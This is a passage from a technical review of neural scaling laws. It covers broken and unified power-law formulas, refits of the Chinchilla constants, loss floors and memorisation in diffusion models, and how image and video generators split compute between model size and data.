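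The same formula also weakens the argument that power laws reveal the structure of data. Suppose that a model's error on each part of a task shrinks exponentially, as e^(−λD), and that the rate λ varies between parts according to a gamma distribution. The average error is then exactly 1 / (1 + D/d)^c, although no single part follows a power law. *Learning curves in natural and artificial systems* (2026) includes a similar result and identifies three mechanisms that produce curves of the same shape: differences between learners, a power-law spectrum, and situations that occur with very unequal frequency. It concludes that nobody can infer the mechanism from the curve. Finding power laws in both text and images is therefore weak evidence that the two share a structure. The experiments that change the data and test a predicted effect on the exponent are better evidence, because they test a mechanism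 directly.

### Power laws with breaks

If the slope changes along the curve, a formula can include the changes. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed one that joins several power laws smoothly. With a single break it is:

y = a + b x^(−c₀) (1 + (x / d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here x is the resource, y is the error and a is the floor. The slope is c₀ before the break and c₀ + c₁ after it. The break is at x = d, and f sets how gradual it is. Each further break adds another factor of the same kind. With c₀ = 0, f = 1 and no floor, the formula reduces to the flat-start curve above.

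Caballero and colleagues acknowledge that a broken power law with enough breaks can fit any smooth curve, so a close fit is weak evidence for it. They tested its forecasts by fitting it to results from smaller training sets and comparing its predictions with results from larger ones. On 72 image-classification tasks, the broken power law gave the best forecast in 69 percent of cases, a plain power law in 3 percent, and a power law with a floor in 4 percent. On 20 language tasks, the shares were 75, 10 and 5 percent.

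The need for breaks is clear for some measures but slight for the loss of language models over the measured range. The image tasks measured the error of a pre-trained model that had to learn new categories from a few examples each. In one ImageNet case, the power law with a floor was off by about 13 percent and the broken law by less than 1 percent. On the pre-training loss of five language models, the power law with a floor was within 0.2 percent, and it beat the broken law for the smallest model. For translation models, the power law's error was 1 to 6 percent, against at most 2 percent for the broken law. Caballero and colleagues also extrapolated published curves for image diffusion models and for Henighan's video models, but did not compare the broken law with simpler formulas there.

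Breaks are also hard to foresee. Caballero and colleagues trained small Transformers to add four-digit numbers and found a sharp break at about 415 training examples. They could predict the rest of the curve only with results from at least 720 examples. Even in a noise-free simulation, they needed results from 415, almost exactly at the break. No known method predicts a sharp break well beyond the largest run, and extrapolating a plain power law means assuming that there is none.

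### One formula for several resources

*Unified Neural Scaling Laws* (Caballero, Jaini and colleagues, 2026) extends the broken law from one resource to several that vary at once, including model size, dataset size, training steps and settings such as the learning rate. When the loss is close to its floor, the formula reduces to the floor plus one power-law term per resource, which is the Chinchilla surface. Further from the floor, other parts of the formula matter. One makes the position of a break in one resource depend on the others. Another caps the loss at the level of random guessing using 1 / (1/R + 1/g), where R is the loss from the power-law terms and g is the loss of a guess. The result is close to the smaller of R and g when they differ greatly. Further terms raise the loss again when a model memorises its training data or when the learning rate is too high. On this account, the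 Chinchilla surface is a local approximation to a larger surface, accurate close to the floor.

The unified formula gave the best extrapolation on 61 percent of 23 image-classification tasks and 89 percent of 9 language tasks. The formulas with a floor and separate power-law terms were not best on any task. On the losses from Hoffmann's own experiments, the Chinchilla form missed the held-out points by 1.7 percent and the unified form by 0.4 percent. The 1.7 percent error is substantial because Chinchilla's reducible loss is only about a tenth of its total loss. Caballero and colleagues also tested simplified versions of the unified formula that can express the same curves but lack some of its constraints. These did worse on most tasks, so the improvement does not come from flexibility alone.

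However, the image results concern classification error, which is a different quantity from the loss of an image generator. Like its predecessor, the unified formula extrapolates past a break only when the fitted runs lie close to it.

A much smaller change to the Chinchilla surface can also matter. The tests in *Skaling* (2026) compare it with a coupled form:

L(N, D) = E + (A / N^α + B / D^β)^γ

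With γ = 1 this is the Chinchilla surface, in which extra data lowers the loss by the same amount for small and large models. With any other γ, the benefit of data depends on model size. On one large grid of language-model runs, this coupled form cut the error for larger models from 1.48 to 0.47, but for the most distant extrapolation the errors were nearly the same, at 2.46 for the Chinchilla form and 2.32 for the coupled form. When the fit used only an L-shaped part of the grid, the errors for the most distant extrapolation were 9.82 for the Chinchilla form and 1.57 for the coupled form. The choice of surface therefore matters most when the runs cover the grid poorly, as they usually do in a new domain.

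### Fitting choices for language models

Even for language, the best-studied case, the constants depend on how researchers fit them. Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 240 of Hoffmann's data points from the colours in a published chart and refitted the loss surface.

| | Floor E | A | B | α | β | Best tokens per parameter at Chinchilla's scale |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hoffmann and colleagues | 1.69 | 406 | 411 | 0.339 | 0.285 | about 70 |
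| Besiroglu and colleagues | 1.82 | 482 | 2,085 | 0.348 | 0.366 | about 20 |

For Chinchilla, the two surfaces give total losses of 1.92 and 1.97, a difference of under 3 percent. But the reducible loss, which is the improvement still available, is 0.23 on the original surface and almost a third lower, at 0.16, on the refit. The order of the exponents also reverses, so the best number of tokens per parameter rises with compute on the original surface and falls slightly on the refit. The two fitted floors for the Abra image generators also conflict.

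The original uncertainty estimate was wrong too. Hoffmann's team put the allocation exponent a between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues calculated that such precision would take about 600,000 training runs, but Hoffmann's team had done a few hundred. The fitting program averaged the errors instead of summing them, which made the result so small that the program stopped early, both in the main fit and in the repeated fits used to estimate the uncertainty. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 introduced a further error, raising the data term by about 13 percent at 100 billion tokens.

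A close straight-line fit does not rule out mistakes of this sort. When Porian and colleagues reproduced Kaplan's high allocation exponent, the fit had an R² of 0.999, where 1 means that the points lie exactly on the line. Their corrected exponent of 0.50 had an R² of 0.997, so the misleading line was slightly straighter. Extrapolation separated the two better. The lowest loss at each budget followed a power law with a floor, and extrapolated well, only when they tuned the optimiser for each model size. They then trained a 901-million-parameter model on a larger budget, and its loss fell on the predicted trend.

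Li, Kudugunta and Zettlemoyer (2025), in *(Mis)Fitting*, surveyed 51 papers on scaling, most of them about language, and found that 45 fitted a power law. Only 28 described how they fitted the curve, and 19 provided analysis code. Most papers that gave the number of data points had fewer than 50, and only 13 of the 51 trained any model with more than 2 billion parameters. A majority did not meaningfully check the law.

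Li and colleagues also refitted three sets of language-model runs, changing one choice at a time. The fitted optimum largely reflected which runs they kept. It was below 18 tokens per parameter at large budgets when they kept only runs with at most 18, and above 22 when they kept only runs with at least 22. On their own models, the fitting error was lowest when every model size used the same learning rate, although tuning the rate for each size is better practice. Kaplan's formula consistently implied that the optimal amount of data was a single data point.

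The central Chinchilla result has nevertheless held up well. The refit by Besiroglu and colleagues agrees with Hoffmann's other two methods on about 20 tokens per parameter, and Schaeffer and colleagues found that counting the parameters in the original data differently did not meaningfully change the result. But establishing this took several teams and a few years, so a single fit in a new domain, with fewer and smaller runs, deserves much less confidence.

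### An intermediate view

A middle view is that the form of the law transfers, but its exponents and the split of compute between model size and data vary by domain. Hestness and colleagues were already close to this view when they wrote that the exponent probably depends on the problem or the data. Henighan's results are also consistent with it, since one formula fitted images, video and maths problems with different exponents and floors. The split can differ as well. Porian and colleagues cite a study by Bachmann's group of simple networks without attention, which found an allocation exponent of 0.35. With ten times the compute, such a network should be about 2.2 times as large and train on about 4.5 times as much data, whereas the Chinchilla rule multiplies each by 3.2. Porian and colleagues said it was an open question whether Hoffmann's law holds for vision.

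This view is easy to defend because it can absorb almost any exponent, so it needs a test that it could fail. A team in a new domain can fit its smaller runs, predict the loss of several larger ones, and compare the result with rival formulas that include a break or a coupling. If the larger runs keep missing in the same direction after careful tuning, the form has not transferred either. The three views lead to different expectations about six features:

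| Feature | General law | Form transfers, constants do not | Local fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Floor | A property of the data that fits can recover | Real, but specific to the domain and its loss | Often just the number that straightens the line |
| Slope | Follows from the structure of the data | Steady within a domain, and measured there | Changes with the range of the runs |
| Split between model size and data | Much the same everywhere | Different for each domain and design | Unreliable until larger runs confirm it |
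| Further resources, such as history length | Extra power-law terms | Extra terms with their own exponents | Possible breaks that a two-resource surface misses |
| Data supply | More data continues the line | Decides which resource limits the model | May leave a domain stuck before the power law starts |
| Trainability | Good tuning restores the law | Varies with the type of network | Poor training can imitate or hide a law |

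## The part of the loss that scale cannot remove

The three views disagree first about whether the loss floor is a property of the data or just a constant chosen to make the scaling curve a straight line. For text, researchers can only estimate the floor by fitting it, because nobody knows the true probabilities of the next word. For diffusion models, they can also calculate a floor from the training data before training and compare it with the losses the models reach. This makes image generation a good place to test whether the floor is a property of the data, although the calculated floor is not always the one that limits the model.

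### Entropy and conditional variance

For language models trained with log loss, the floor is the entropy of the data, which is the average loss of a predictor that knows the true probabilities. Suppose a sentence can continue with three words, whose true probabilities are 0.5, 0.25 and 0.25. A perfect predictor has an average loss of 1.04, while a model that gives each word a probability of one third averages 1.10. The difference of 0.06 is the model's reducible loss. Hoffmann and colleagues interpreted the constant E in their loss surface as the entropy of the data.

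Image generators and many scientific models train on squared error instead. Let x be the input, y the target, f(x) the model's prediction, and m(x) the average of all the targets that can occur with input x. The loss then splits into two parts:

average of (y − f(x))² = average of (y − m(x))² + average of (m(x) − f(x))²

The second part is zero if the model always predicts m(x). The first part is the average conditional variance, or how much the target still varies among cases with the same input. It does not depend on the model, so it is the floor on the loss.

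The floor therefore depends on how much information the input contains about the target. Suppose a model predicts where a simulated ball, moving in a straight line at constant speed, will be one second later. If the input contains the ball's position and velocity, it determines the answer and the floor is zero. If the input contains only the position, and velocities vary with a standard deviation of 2 metres per second, the floor is 4 square metres for a model of any size. Adding the position one second earlier makes the floor zero again, because the two positions determine the velocity.

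In a fully observed simulation, the current state determines the next one apart from rounding errors, so the total loss and the reducible loss are nearly the same. Share-price forecasting has a large irreducible loss, because past prices leave most of the next change undetermined. Denoising also has a large irreducible loss, which comes from noise that the training's designer adds deliberately.

### Why a perfect denoiser still has a loss

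Flow matching, the form of diffusion training that most recent image generators use, repeats four steps:

1. Take a clean image x₀ from the training data and an array of random noise ε of the same shape.
2. Draw a random noise level t between 0 and 1, and mix the two: x_t = (1 − t) x₀ + t ε. At t = 0 the mixture is the clean image, and at t = 1 it is pure noise.
3. Give the network x_t and t, and have it predict the velocity v = ε − x₀, which is the direction from the image to the noise.
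4. Compute the squared difference between the predicted and the true velocity, and adjust the weights to reduce it.

The loss is averaged over images, noise and noise levels. The program generates a new image by starting from pure noise and following the predicted velocity backwards in small steps.

Older diffusion models mix image and noise in other proportions and predict the noise or the clean image. *Diagnosing and Improving Diffusion Models by Estimating the Optimal Loss Value* (Xu, Luo et al., 2025) shows that these variants are interchangeable. The network is given x_t, so a prediction of the clean image determines the predictions of the noise and the velocity. In flow matching, v equals (x_t − x₀) / t, so at each noise level the velocity loss is the clean-image loss divided by t². The floors for different targets therefore differ by a known factor at each noise level, and a floor's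 size is meaningful only when the target is specified.

The floor is positive because different clean images can lead to the same noisy one. Take a dataset of one-pixel images, each of which is +1 or −1 with equal probability, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ = 1. If the noisy value is 0.5, the original was +1 with 73 percent probability. The prediction with the lowest expected squared error is the probability-weighted average of the two possibilities, 0.46, although the original is always +1 or −1. Averaged over all images and noise, the lowest possible loss is 0.45. It is 0.07 with σ = 0.5 and 0.80 with σ = 2. As the noise grows further, it approaches 1, the variance of the images, because the noisy image contains almost no information about the original.

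A restricted network has a higher floor than this. *Generalization Dynamics of Linear Diffusion Models* (2025) derives the residual loss of the best linear denoiser, which depends only on the mean and covariance of the data. For the one-pixel images at σ = 1, the best linear prediction is half the noisy value, and its loss is 0.50. The extra 0.05 comes from the network design, but a scaling study that trains only linear networks cannot distinguish it from the loss that no network can remove.

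### Calculating the floor

For a network that predicts the clean image, Xu and colleagues express the floor at noise level σ as the difference of two averages:

floor(σ) = average of ‖x₀‖² − average of ‖m(x_σ)‖²

Here x_σ is the noisy image, m(x_σ) is the probability-weighted average of the clean images that could have produced it, and ‖ ‖² is the sum of squared pixel values. For the one-pixel images at σ = 1, the first average is 1 and the second is 0.55, which gives the floor of 0.45. The floor depends on the data and the noise but not on the network.

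The first average takes one pass through the dataset. The second takes much more computation because m(x_σ) is a weighted average over every training image, with weights exp(−‖x_σ − x₀‖² / 2σ²), and must be recomputed for many noisy images. The number of comparisons grows with the square of the dataset size, so a million images need about a trillion comparisons at every noise level.

Xu and colleagues reduced the computation by comparing each noisy image with a random subset of a few thousand training images. If the subset omits the source image, from which the noisy one was made, the estimate can be far off, because the source carries almost all the weight at low noise. If the subset always includes the source, the estimated floor is too low, because each other image in a subset of L represents about N/L images from the full dataset of N, while the source represents only itself. They therefore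 kept the source in the subset but divided its weight by a constant C, and a value of about 4N/L worked well. They compared the estimators with the full calculation on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, at a medium noise level.

| Estimator | Relative error | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Random subset | 572% | not given |
| Subset that always includes the source image | 55% | 12 minutes |
| Same subset, source weight divided by C | 4% | about 12 minutes |
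| Search for nearest neighbours in the whole dataset | 3% | about 67 minutes |

For ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the calculation took about a day on 2,400 processor cores. In each dataset, the floor stayed near zero up to a critical noise level, rose quickly above it, and levelled off at the variance of the data. Most of the trained models that Xu and colleagues checked on CIFAR-10 were furthest above the floor at medium noise levels (σ between about 0.14 and 7).

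### A scaling test with the floor subtracted

Xu and colleagues then tested whether the floor matters for scaling laws. They trained EDM2 image generators with 120 million to 1.5 billion parameters on ImageNet at 64×64 and 512×512 pixels. At each amount of compute F, they took the lowest loss that any model size had reached. They then measured how close these points came to a straight line on logarithmic axes, using the correlation coefficient, whose absolute value is 1 for a perfect line.

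At a noise level of about σ = 80, where almost nothing of the image remains, the correlation was 0.82 for the raw loss and 0.94 after they subtracted the floor. At low noise levels the subtraction made little difference, because the floor there is tiny compared with the loss. For the loss averaged over all noise levels, they report a correlation of 0.992 at 64 pixels and 0.986 at 512 pixels, with these laws:

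64 pixels: L = 0.3675 F^(−0.014) + 0.015

512 pixels: L = 0.9493 F^(−0.014) + 0.001

The improvement at high noise is evidence for a floor. A fitted floor straightens the line by construction, but Xu and colleagues calculated theirs from the images alone, so subtracting it could have made the line less straight. The evidence is still limited because the test compares how straight two curves are and does not predict the loss of a larger model, and Porian and colleagues showed for text that a misleading line can be very straight.

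The exponent of 0.014 is also very small. Ten times the compute removes about 3 percent of the reducible loss, and halving that loss would take about 3 × 10^21 times the compute. Henighan and colleagues found compute exponents of 0.10 to 0.19 for images, with a different kind of generator and a different loss. Underestimating the floor flattens the fitted line, so the small exponent may mean that the true floor is well above 0.015.

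### Opposite floors from the same runs

Fitted floors can depend on a single training run. Chickering and colleagues fitted a floor plus a power law in compute to their six Abra image generators, once with all six models and once without the smallest, which they consider an outlier:

With all six models: L = 1.37 C^(−0.0371) + 0.387

Without the smallest: L = 1.20 C^(−0.0140) + 0.005

The first formula implies that about two thirds of the largest model's loss is irreducible, while the second implies less than one percent. Yet the two curves nearly coincide across the experiments' range of 10^19 to 10^22 FLOPs.

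| Training compute (FLOPs) | Loss with a floor of 0.387 | Loss with a floor of 0.005 |
|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 0.658 | 0.656 |
| 10^22 | 0.597 | 0.596 |
| 10^25 | 0.549 | 0.541 |
| 10^28 | 0.513 | 0.492 |
| Unlimited | 0.387 | 0.005 |

The differences in the first two rows are about as large as the rounding error in the published constants. At 10^25 FLOPs, a thousand times the largest run, the forecasts still differ by only 1.5 percent. The formulas differ much more in how much compute they predict a given loss requires. For a loss of 0.50, the first gives about 2 × 10^29 FLOPs, roughly 60 times as much as the second, which gives about 3 × 10^27.

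Chickering and colleagues tried other ways of fitting the same runs, and the estimated floor ranged from 0 to 0.46. Dropping the largest model while keeping the smallest raised it from 0.387 to 0.462. Fitting the highest power law that lies below all the measured points gave 0.008 with or without the smallest model. They could not fit the full Chinchilla surface because the runs did not determine its constants. The best number of tokens per parameter hardly changed, at 186 with the smallest model and 199 without it. Abra's runs are therefore a reasonable guide to the next training run but provide almost no information about the eventual limit.

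A floor is more credible when the fit that includes it also correctly predicts the loss of much larger runs. In *Towards Precise Scaling Laws for Video Diffusion Transformers*, Yin, Zhao and colleagues (2024) fitted a Chinchilla-style surface to video generators with 17 million to 260 million parameters and found a floor of 0.4856. They then trained a model with 1.07 billion parameters on 10 billion tokens, and its loss was within 0.03 percent of the prediction. The loss of a 0.72-billion-parameter model trained on 140 billion tokens, using nearly 100 times the largest compute budget in their iso-FLOP profiles, was within 0.15 percent. At 100 times the largest Abra run, the two Abra formulas differ by about 1 percent, so a check this accurate could probably distinguish them.

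Yin and colleagues use a squared-error loss, so its floor is an average variance, although they describe it as the entropy of the training data. This floor depends on the noise levels and the prediction target as well as on the videos, so it is not comparable with the Chinchilla floor of 1.69 for text.

### A separate law for each noise level

A diffusion loss averages over many denoising tasks of very different difficulty, and each has its own floor. Chickering and colleagues calculated the floor of the velocity loss at both ends of the noise range. At t = 0 the input is a clean image and contains no information about the noise, so the best prediction leaves an error equal to the variance of the noise, which is 1. At t = 1 the input is pure noise and contains no information about the image, so the remaining error is the average squared size of the image data. They consider the floor intractable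 at the noise levels in between.

They therefore evaluated each model on 100,000 samples, sorted the results into ten equal bins by noise level, and fitted a power law in compute, L = A C^(−α), to the loss in each bin. All ten fits were good, but the exponents differed, so the loss stops improving early at some noise levels and keeps falling quickly at others. At both ends of the noise range the loss was already close to its floor, and most of the reducible loss was in the middle.

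These ten fits do not include a floor, so their exponents have the same weakness as Kaplan's for text. A small exponent at either end of the noise range may only reflect the size of the floor there. Measuring how quickly the model learns at each noise level would require subtracting a floor in each bin, as Xu and colleagues did at single noise levels.

The bins also help to explain why the floor for the total loss is so unstable. The total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, so it is not a power law. As compute grows, the quickly falling bins shrink and the slowest ones dominate, so the total curve gradually flattens. A formula with one exponent and one floor can only fit this flattening with its floor term, so the fitted floor depends on which part of the curve the runs cover.

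### The floor of a finite training set

The calculation by Xu and colleagues treats the training images as the only images that exist. For a finite set, the perfect denoiser is a weighted average of the training images, and at low noise nearly all the weight falls on one of them. A generator using this denoiser would only reproduce its training data. *Generalization, memorization, and overfitting for diffusion models* (2026) describes the result as essentially nearest-neighbour retrieval. *An exact information theory of generalization phase transitions in Bayesian diffusion models* (2026) notes that trained networks do not behave like this.

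The loss therefore has two floors. The training-set floor is the lowest possible loss on the images in the dataset, and a model that reaches it has memorised them. The population floor is the lowest possible loss on new images from the same source. The training-set floor is lower on average, because the ideal denoiser for the whole population would on average reach the population floor on the training images too, and memorising those images can only reduce the loss further.

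An artificial example shows how large the difference can be. Suppose each image consists of 3,072 independent pixel values drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and the noise also has a variance of 1. The best prediction for a new image is half of each noisy value, which gives a population floor of 0.5 per pixel. In a training set of a million such images, a noisy version of one image is so much closer to its source that every other image is less likely by a factor of roughly e^3072. The perfect denoiser for this set therefore identifies the source every time, and the training-set floor is effectively zero.

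Real photographs have far fewer independent directions than this, so the gap is smaller, but Xu and colleagues measured the same effect. They found a lower critical noise level for ImageNet at 64 pixels than for FFHQ, a smaller collection of faces at the same resolution, and attribute the difference to the number of images. Because the floor changes with the size of the dataset, it partly reflects how easy the dataset is to memorise.

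Which floor matters depends on how many times the model trains on each image. *The Physics of Data and Tasks* (2025) reports that in its experiments the training loss and the loss on held-out images first fall together, then separate when the model starts to copy training images. The time before copying starts grows roughly in proportion to the number of images. Kaiser and Kollmann (2026), in *Beyond Sample Copying*, found that the gap opens at medium noise levels. They explain that a model's errors prevent it from recalling individual images exactly, and that this imprecision lets it generalise. Xu and colleagues trained a flow-matching model on only 5,000 CIFAR-10 images, and it produced no copies in the first 2,000 passes through the data. After 4,000 passes, about 2 percent of its images were copies. With their own training schedule, the same network produced none.

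Model size also matters. *On the Edge of Memorization in Diffusion Models* (2025) proposes that a network memorises when a denoiser that has stored as many images as the network's size allows would have a lower training loss than one that generalises. By this rule, enlarging the model without adding data eventually changes which floor the training loss approaches, which would cause a break in its scaling law.

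The population floor is the relevant one for Abra. By the compute-optimal point, its smallest model had seen only an eighth of the 100 million training images, and its largest had seen each image about four times. Chickering and colleagues also fitted the loss on a separate evaluation set, where memorising the training images would not lower it. Xu and colleagues subtracted a training-set floor of 0.015, which they use as a reference point for how well a model fits its data and state that they do not intend models to reach. If their EDM2 models were approaching a higher population floor, subtracting 0.015 would leave most of that floor in the loss treated as reducible, which could explain the exponent of 0.014. The choice of floor has a strong effect in Abra's two fits, where raising it from 0.005 to 0.387 raises the exponent from 0.014 to 0.037.

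Researchers have estimated the population floor for photographs, but only for denoising. In *Natural Image Denoising* (2011), Levin and Nadler used 10 billion small image patches to calculate a lower bound on the error of any denoiser that looks at a small window around each pixel. The best algorithms of the time could improve by only about 0.1 decibels, or 2 percent of the squared error. In *Patch Complexity, Finite Pixel Correlations* (2012), Levin, Nadler and colleagues extended the estimate to larger windows and found that the lowest possible error falls as a power law in window size, towards a limit above zero.

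For two levels of heavy noise, the estimated bounds were 0.7 and 1 decibel better than BM3D, a leading conventional algorithm. The neural networks in *Image denoising with multi-layer perceptrons, part 1* (2012) beat BM3D by 0.32 and 0.36 decibels, closing about half of the first gap and a third of the second. These results stayed within the bounds, but some of the largest gains were on complicated textures, where Levin and colleagues had expected the least room for improvement.

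## How image and video generators divide compute between model size and data

Researchers are uncertain how far an image generator's loss can eventually fall, but this matters much less when a developer divides a compute budget between model size and data. The best split depends on which model size has the lowest loss at a given budget, and researchers can read that from training curves without knowing the minimum possible loss. The teams that have measured the best split for images all found that it uses more training tokens per parameter than the 20 of the Chinchilla rule. Their figures range from about 60 to more than 400, and they disagree about whether model size and data should grow at the same rate.

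The spread in tokens per parameter comes partly from differences in what counts as a token. Most current generators are latent diffusion models, in which a separate frozen network, the image encoder, compresses each picture before the generator receives it. In the Abra models, the encoder turns a 512-by-512-pixel picture into a 64-by-64 grid, and the generator merges the grid cells in groups of four, leaving 1,024 tokens that each cover 16 by 16 pixels. In next-pixel prediction, where a Transformer predicts each pixel from the ones before it, a token is a single pixel, so a 32-by-32-pixel thumbnail also has 1,024 tokens. Some teams also count caption tokens. Tokens per parameter are therefore only a rough guide across studies, and the allocation exponents are easier to compare because they do not depend on which unit is used.

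### The best number of tokens per parameter

The six Abra models, with 60 million to 2 billion parameters, generate 512 by 512 pixel images from captions. Chickering and colleagues trained each one for about 190,000 steps and increased the number of images per step in proportion to model size, so every run ended at about 400 image tokens per parameter. This put the optimal split of compute between model size and data inside the measured range. Because the learning rate stayed constant, they could treat any checkpoint (a copy of the model saved during training) as the end of a shorter run. They therefore needed only six long runs, while Hoffmann's team trained more than 400 models for the same purpose.

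To find the optimum, they fitted a power law with a floor at each ratio of tokens to parameters and compared the fitted losses at equal compute. The loss was lowest at about 200 image tokens per parameter at almost every compute budget. Other ways of fitting the same evaluation losses gave 183 to 202, and leaving out any one of the five main models gave 188 to 207. The raw training loss, which they considered too noisy to use, gave 227. Noise in the evaluation loss alone leaves a wider range of possible optima, from 180 to 270. At 200 tokens per parameter, a generator with a billion parameters needs 200 billion image tokens, or about 195 million pictures, while a language model of that size needs about 20 billion text tokens.

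Ge, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Chimera*, fitted the full Chinchilla surface, which Abra's six runs could not determine. Chimera is a family of image and video generators from Adobe. Most of its layers replace attention, in which the network compares every token with every other, with a cheaper running summary of the sequence. Most layers also contain 56 small subnetworks called experts, of which each token uses only eight. Ge and colleagues therefore let N count only the active parameters, the ones that process a given token, because these determine the compute. They trained 36 image runs with 29 model sizes at 256 by 256 pixels and obtained:

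L(N, D) = 0.126 + 5.28 / N^0.315 + 33.8 / D^0.336

For a model with a billion active parameters trained on 200 billion tokens, N^0.315 is about 684, so the size term is 5.28 / 684, or 0.0077. D^0.336 is about 6,270, so the data term is 0.0054. Adding the floor gives a loss of 0.139. The floor makes up 91 percent of that loss, compared with 87 percent for the Chinchilla model, which had 70 times as many parameters. Under the minimum condition from the Chinchilla derivation, the best amount of data for this model is 83 billion tokens, or 83 per active parameter.

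*Rethinking Generative Image Pretraining* (Yan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) found that models trained to predict the next pixel need more data per parameter than language models. Henighan's team had used the same approach for images in 2020. Yan and colleagues started from five Transformers with 10 million to 449 million parameters and made six variants of each by halving or doubling its depth, its width or both. They trained each model and its variants with the same number of FLOPs, which gave 35 runs for each of three image sizes, or 105 in total. For images of 32 by 32 pixels, the best ratio was more than 400 tokens per parameter. They think the ratio is so high because a single pixel conveys much less than a word, since the same pixel value could belong to a cat, a car or the sky.

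They also tested a forecast at a budget of 3.5 × 10^20 FLOPs, five times the largest in their profiles for pictures of this size. They predicted that a simple classifier using the network's internal features would label 46.39 percent of test photographs correctly, and the model they then trained reached 46.41 percent. An accurate forecast is stronger evidence than a close fit to existing data, although this one concerns classification and not the pre-training loss.

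Mao, Ge and colleagues (2026), in *Know, Then Draw*, split image generation into two stages. A Transformer first turns a caption into a sequence of codes describing the picture's content, and a diffusion model then renders the codes as pixels. They trained 18 models for the first stage, with 56 million to 2.4 billion parameters, and 14 for the second. For comparison, they trained eight ordinary diffusion models from scratch, directly on pixels. Each code covers 28 by 28 pixels, so a picture of 256 by 256 pixels has about 84 codes. The token count also includes the caption and a position marker for every code, so fewer than half of the tokens are image codes. Several people worked on both this study and Chimera, so the two are not independent.

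The next table compares the fitted surfaces. The last two columns follow from the constants in the other studies' formulas.

| Surface | Size exponent α | Data exponent β | Compute exponent | Best tokens per parameter at 1 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text, Hoffmann and colleagues | 0.339 | 0.285 | 0.15 | 29 |
| Text, refit by Besiroglu and colleagues | 0.348 | 0.366 | 0.18 | 23 |
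| Images, Ge and colleagues | 0.315 | 0.336 | 0.16 | 83 |
| Video, Ge and colleagues | 0.330 | 0.394 | 0.18 | 83 |
| Image codes, Mao and colleagues | 0.471 | 0.439 | 0.23 | 470 |
| Pixel diffusion from scratch, Mao and colleagues | 0.345 | 0.863 | 0.25 | 40 |

Chimera's image exponents are within about 0.03 of the refitted text exponents, a smaller gap than the one between the two fits to Hoffmann's own text data. This is good evidence that the exponents, and not only the form of the law, can carry over from text to images. The coefficients do not carry over, since by the same calculation a Chimera image model needs three to four times as many tokens per parameter as a language model. Abra's figure is ten times the Chinchilla rule.

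The other rows are less encouraging. The pixel diffusion models have a data exponent of 0.86, more than twice Chimera's, even though both fits use a flow-matching loss. Abra's compute exponent is 0.014 or 0.037, depending on the floor, against 0.16 for Chimera. Chimera's floors are nearly equal for images and video, at 0.126 and 0.124, which is odd because a diffusion floor should depend on the data. Ge and colleagues suggest that the values match because both fits used the same network design and encoder, which would make the fitted floor partly a property of the model.

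### The cost of missing the optimum

Chickering and colleagues also measured how much an image generator's loss rises when developers save on running costs by training a smaller model on more data than is optimal. At fixed compute, training with twice the optimal number of tokens per parameter raised Abra's loss by less than 0.5 percent. In one published set of language-model runs, the same change raised the largest model's loss by about 4 percent, nearly 20 times as much. They conclude that overtraining a diffusion model does almost no harm but undertraining one is catastrophic, so a developer in doubt should choose the smaller model.

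The small percentage is partly misleading because Abra's loss hardly changes with compute, falling only 9 percent over a thousandfold increase. On either of Abra's fitted curves, a 0.5 percent higher loss is equivalent to using about 30 percent less compute. If the true penalty is closer to the 0.2 percent implied by the comparison with language models, about 15 percent of the compute is wasted.

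The contrast with language is also uncertain. Doubling the tokens per parameter at fixed compute divides the model size by 1.41 and multiplies the data by 1.41. On the Chinchilla surface for text, this raises the size term by about 13 percent and lowers the data term by about 10 percent, so the reducible loss rises by less than 1 percent. Chimera's image surface gives a similar rise of 0.6 percent. The 4 percent penalty must therefore come from some feature of those language runs that the surface doesn't capture. The surface is also nearly symmetric, so halving the ratio raises the loss about as much as doubling it. If undertraining really is much worse for Abra, the Chinchilla form doesn't capture that either.

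Loss changes little near the optimum, so the optimum is hard to locate, as it was for text. On Chimera's loss surface, a billion-parameter model trained on 200 tokens per parameter uses 1.2 × 10^21 FLOPs. The best model for that budget has 1.6 billion active parameters and trains on 81 tokens per parameter, but its reducible loss is only about 1 percent lower. Getting the same improvement from extra compute would take about 7 percent more. The gap between Abra's 200 tokens per parameter and Chimera's 83 therefore corresponds to only a small difference in loss.

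### Whether model size or data should grow faster

*Scaling Laws for Diffusion Transformers* (2024), by Zhengyang Liang's group, was one of the first compute-optimal studies of text-to-image diffusion. The group found that the best model size grows as compute to the power 0.57 and the best amount of data as compute to the power 0.43. Their iso-FLOP profiles used fewer than 10^19 FLOPs, and they extrapolated the result to 10^21. Abra's exponents are 0.495 and 0.505, so model size and data should grow at nearly the same rate. Over a thousandfold increase in compute, the 2024 rule makes the model about 1.7 times as large as Abra's rule does, with correspondingly less data. Chickering and colleagues warn that the 2024 rule would leave the largest models undertrained.

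The Abra paper also argues that the 2024 estimate of the ratio itself, 287 tokens per parameter for a billion-parameter model, is too high. That estimate counts caption tokens and applies to images of 256 by 256 pixels. Counting 256 caption tokens per image raises Abra's ratio at 512 pixels from 200 to 250, and the paper predicts a lower value for smaller images. But captions add proportionally more to the count when images are smaller. An Abra image of 256 by 256 pixels has only 256 image tokens, so including the caption would double the optimum at that size from 165 to 330 tokens per parameter. The two studies' ratios may therefore agree, and the conflict between them is mostly about how the ratio grows.

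Tuning is the most likely explanation for the difference in growth. The best learning rate depends on the size of the network, and Ge and colleagues used a rule that adjusts it for every part of every model. They then repeated the image study with one learning rate for all sizes. The exponent for model size rose from 0.505 to 0.588 when estimated from the envelope of the training curves, and from 0.481 to 0.581 when estimated from iso-FLOP profiles. Both higher values are close to the 0.57 from 2024. Porian's group corrected the same kind of error in text models. The experiment shows that poor tuning is enough to produce such an exponent, but the 2024 models had a different design from Chimera, so it does not show that poor tuning caused the 2024 result.

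The same problem could affect the next-pixel results. Yan and colleagues found that the loss-minimizing model size grew as compute to the power 0.55, lower than the 0.65 that Henighan's team reported for images of the same size. They attribute the older value to the earlier team's use of unfinished long runs in place of complete short ones. Every run in their own study completed its own schedule, but they used the same peak learning rate for all their models, which could have raised their exponent.

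The next table gives the model-size exponent from each fitting method. An exponent above one half means the model should grow faster than the data.

| Models | Envelope of training curves | Iso-FLOP profiles | Parametric fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abra, images | 0.470 | 0.495 | not determined |
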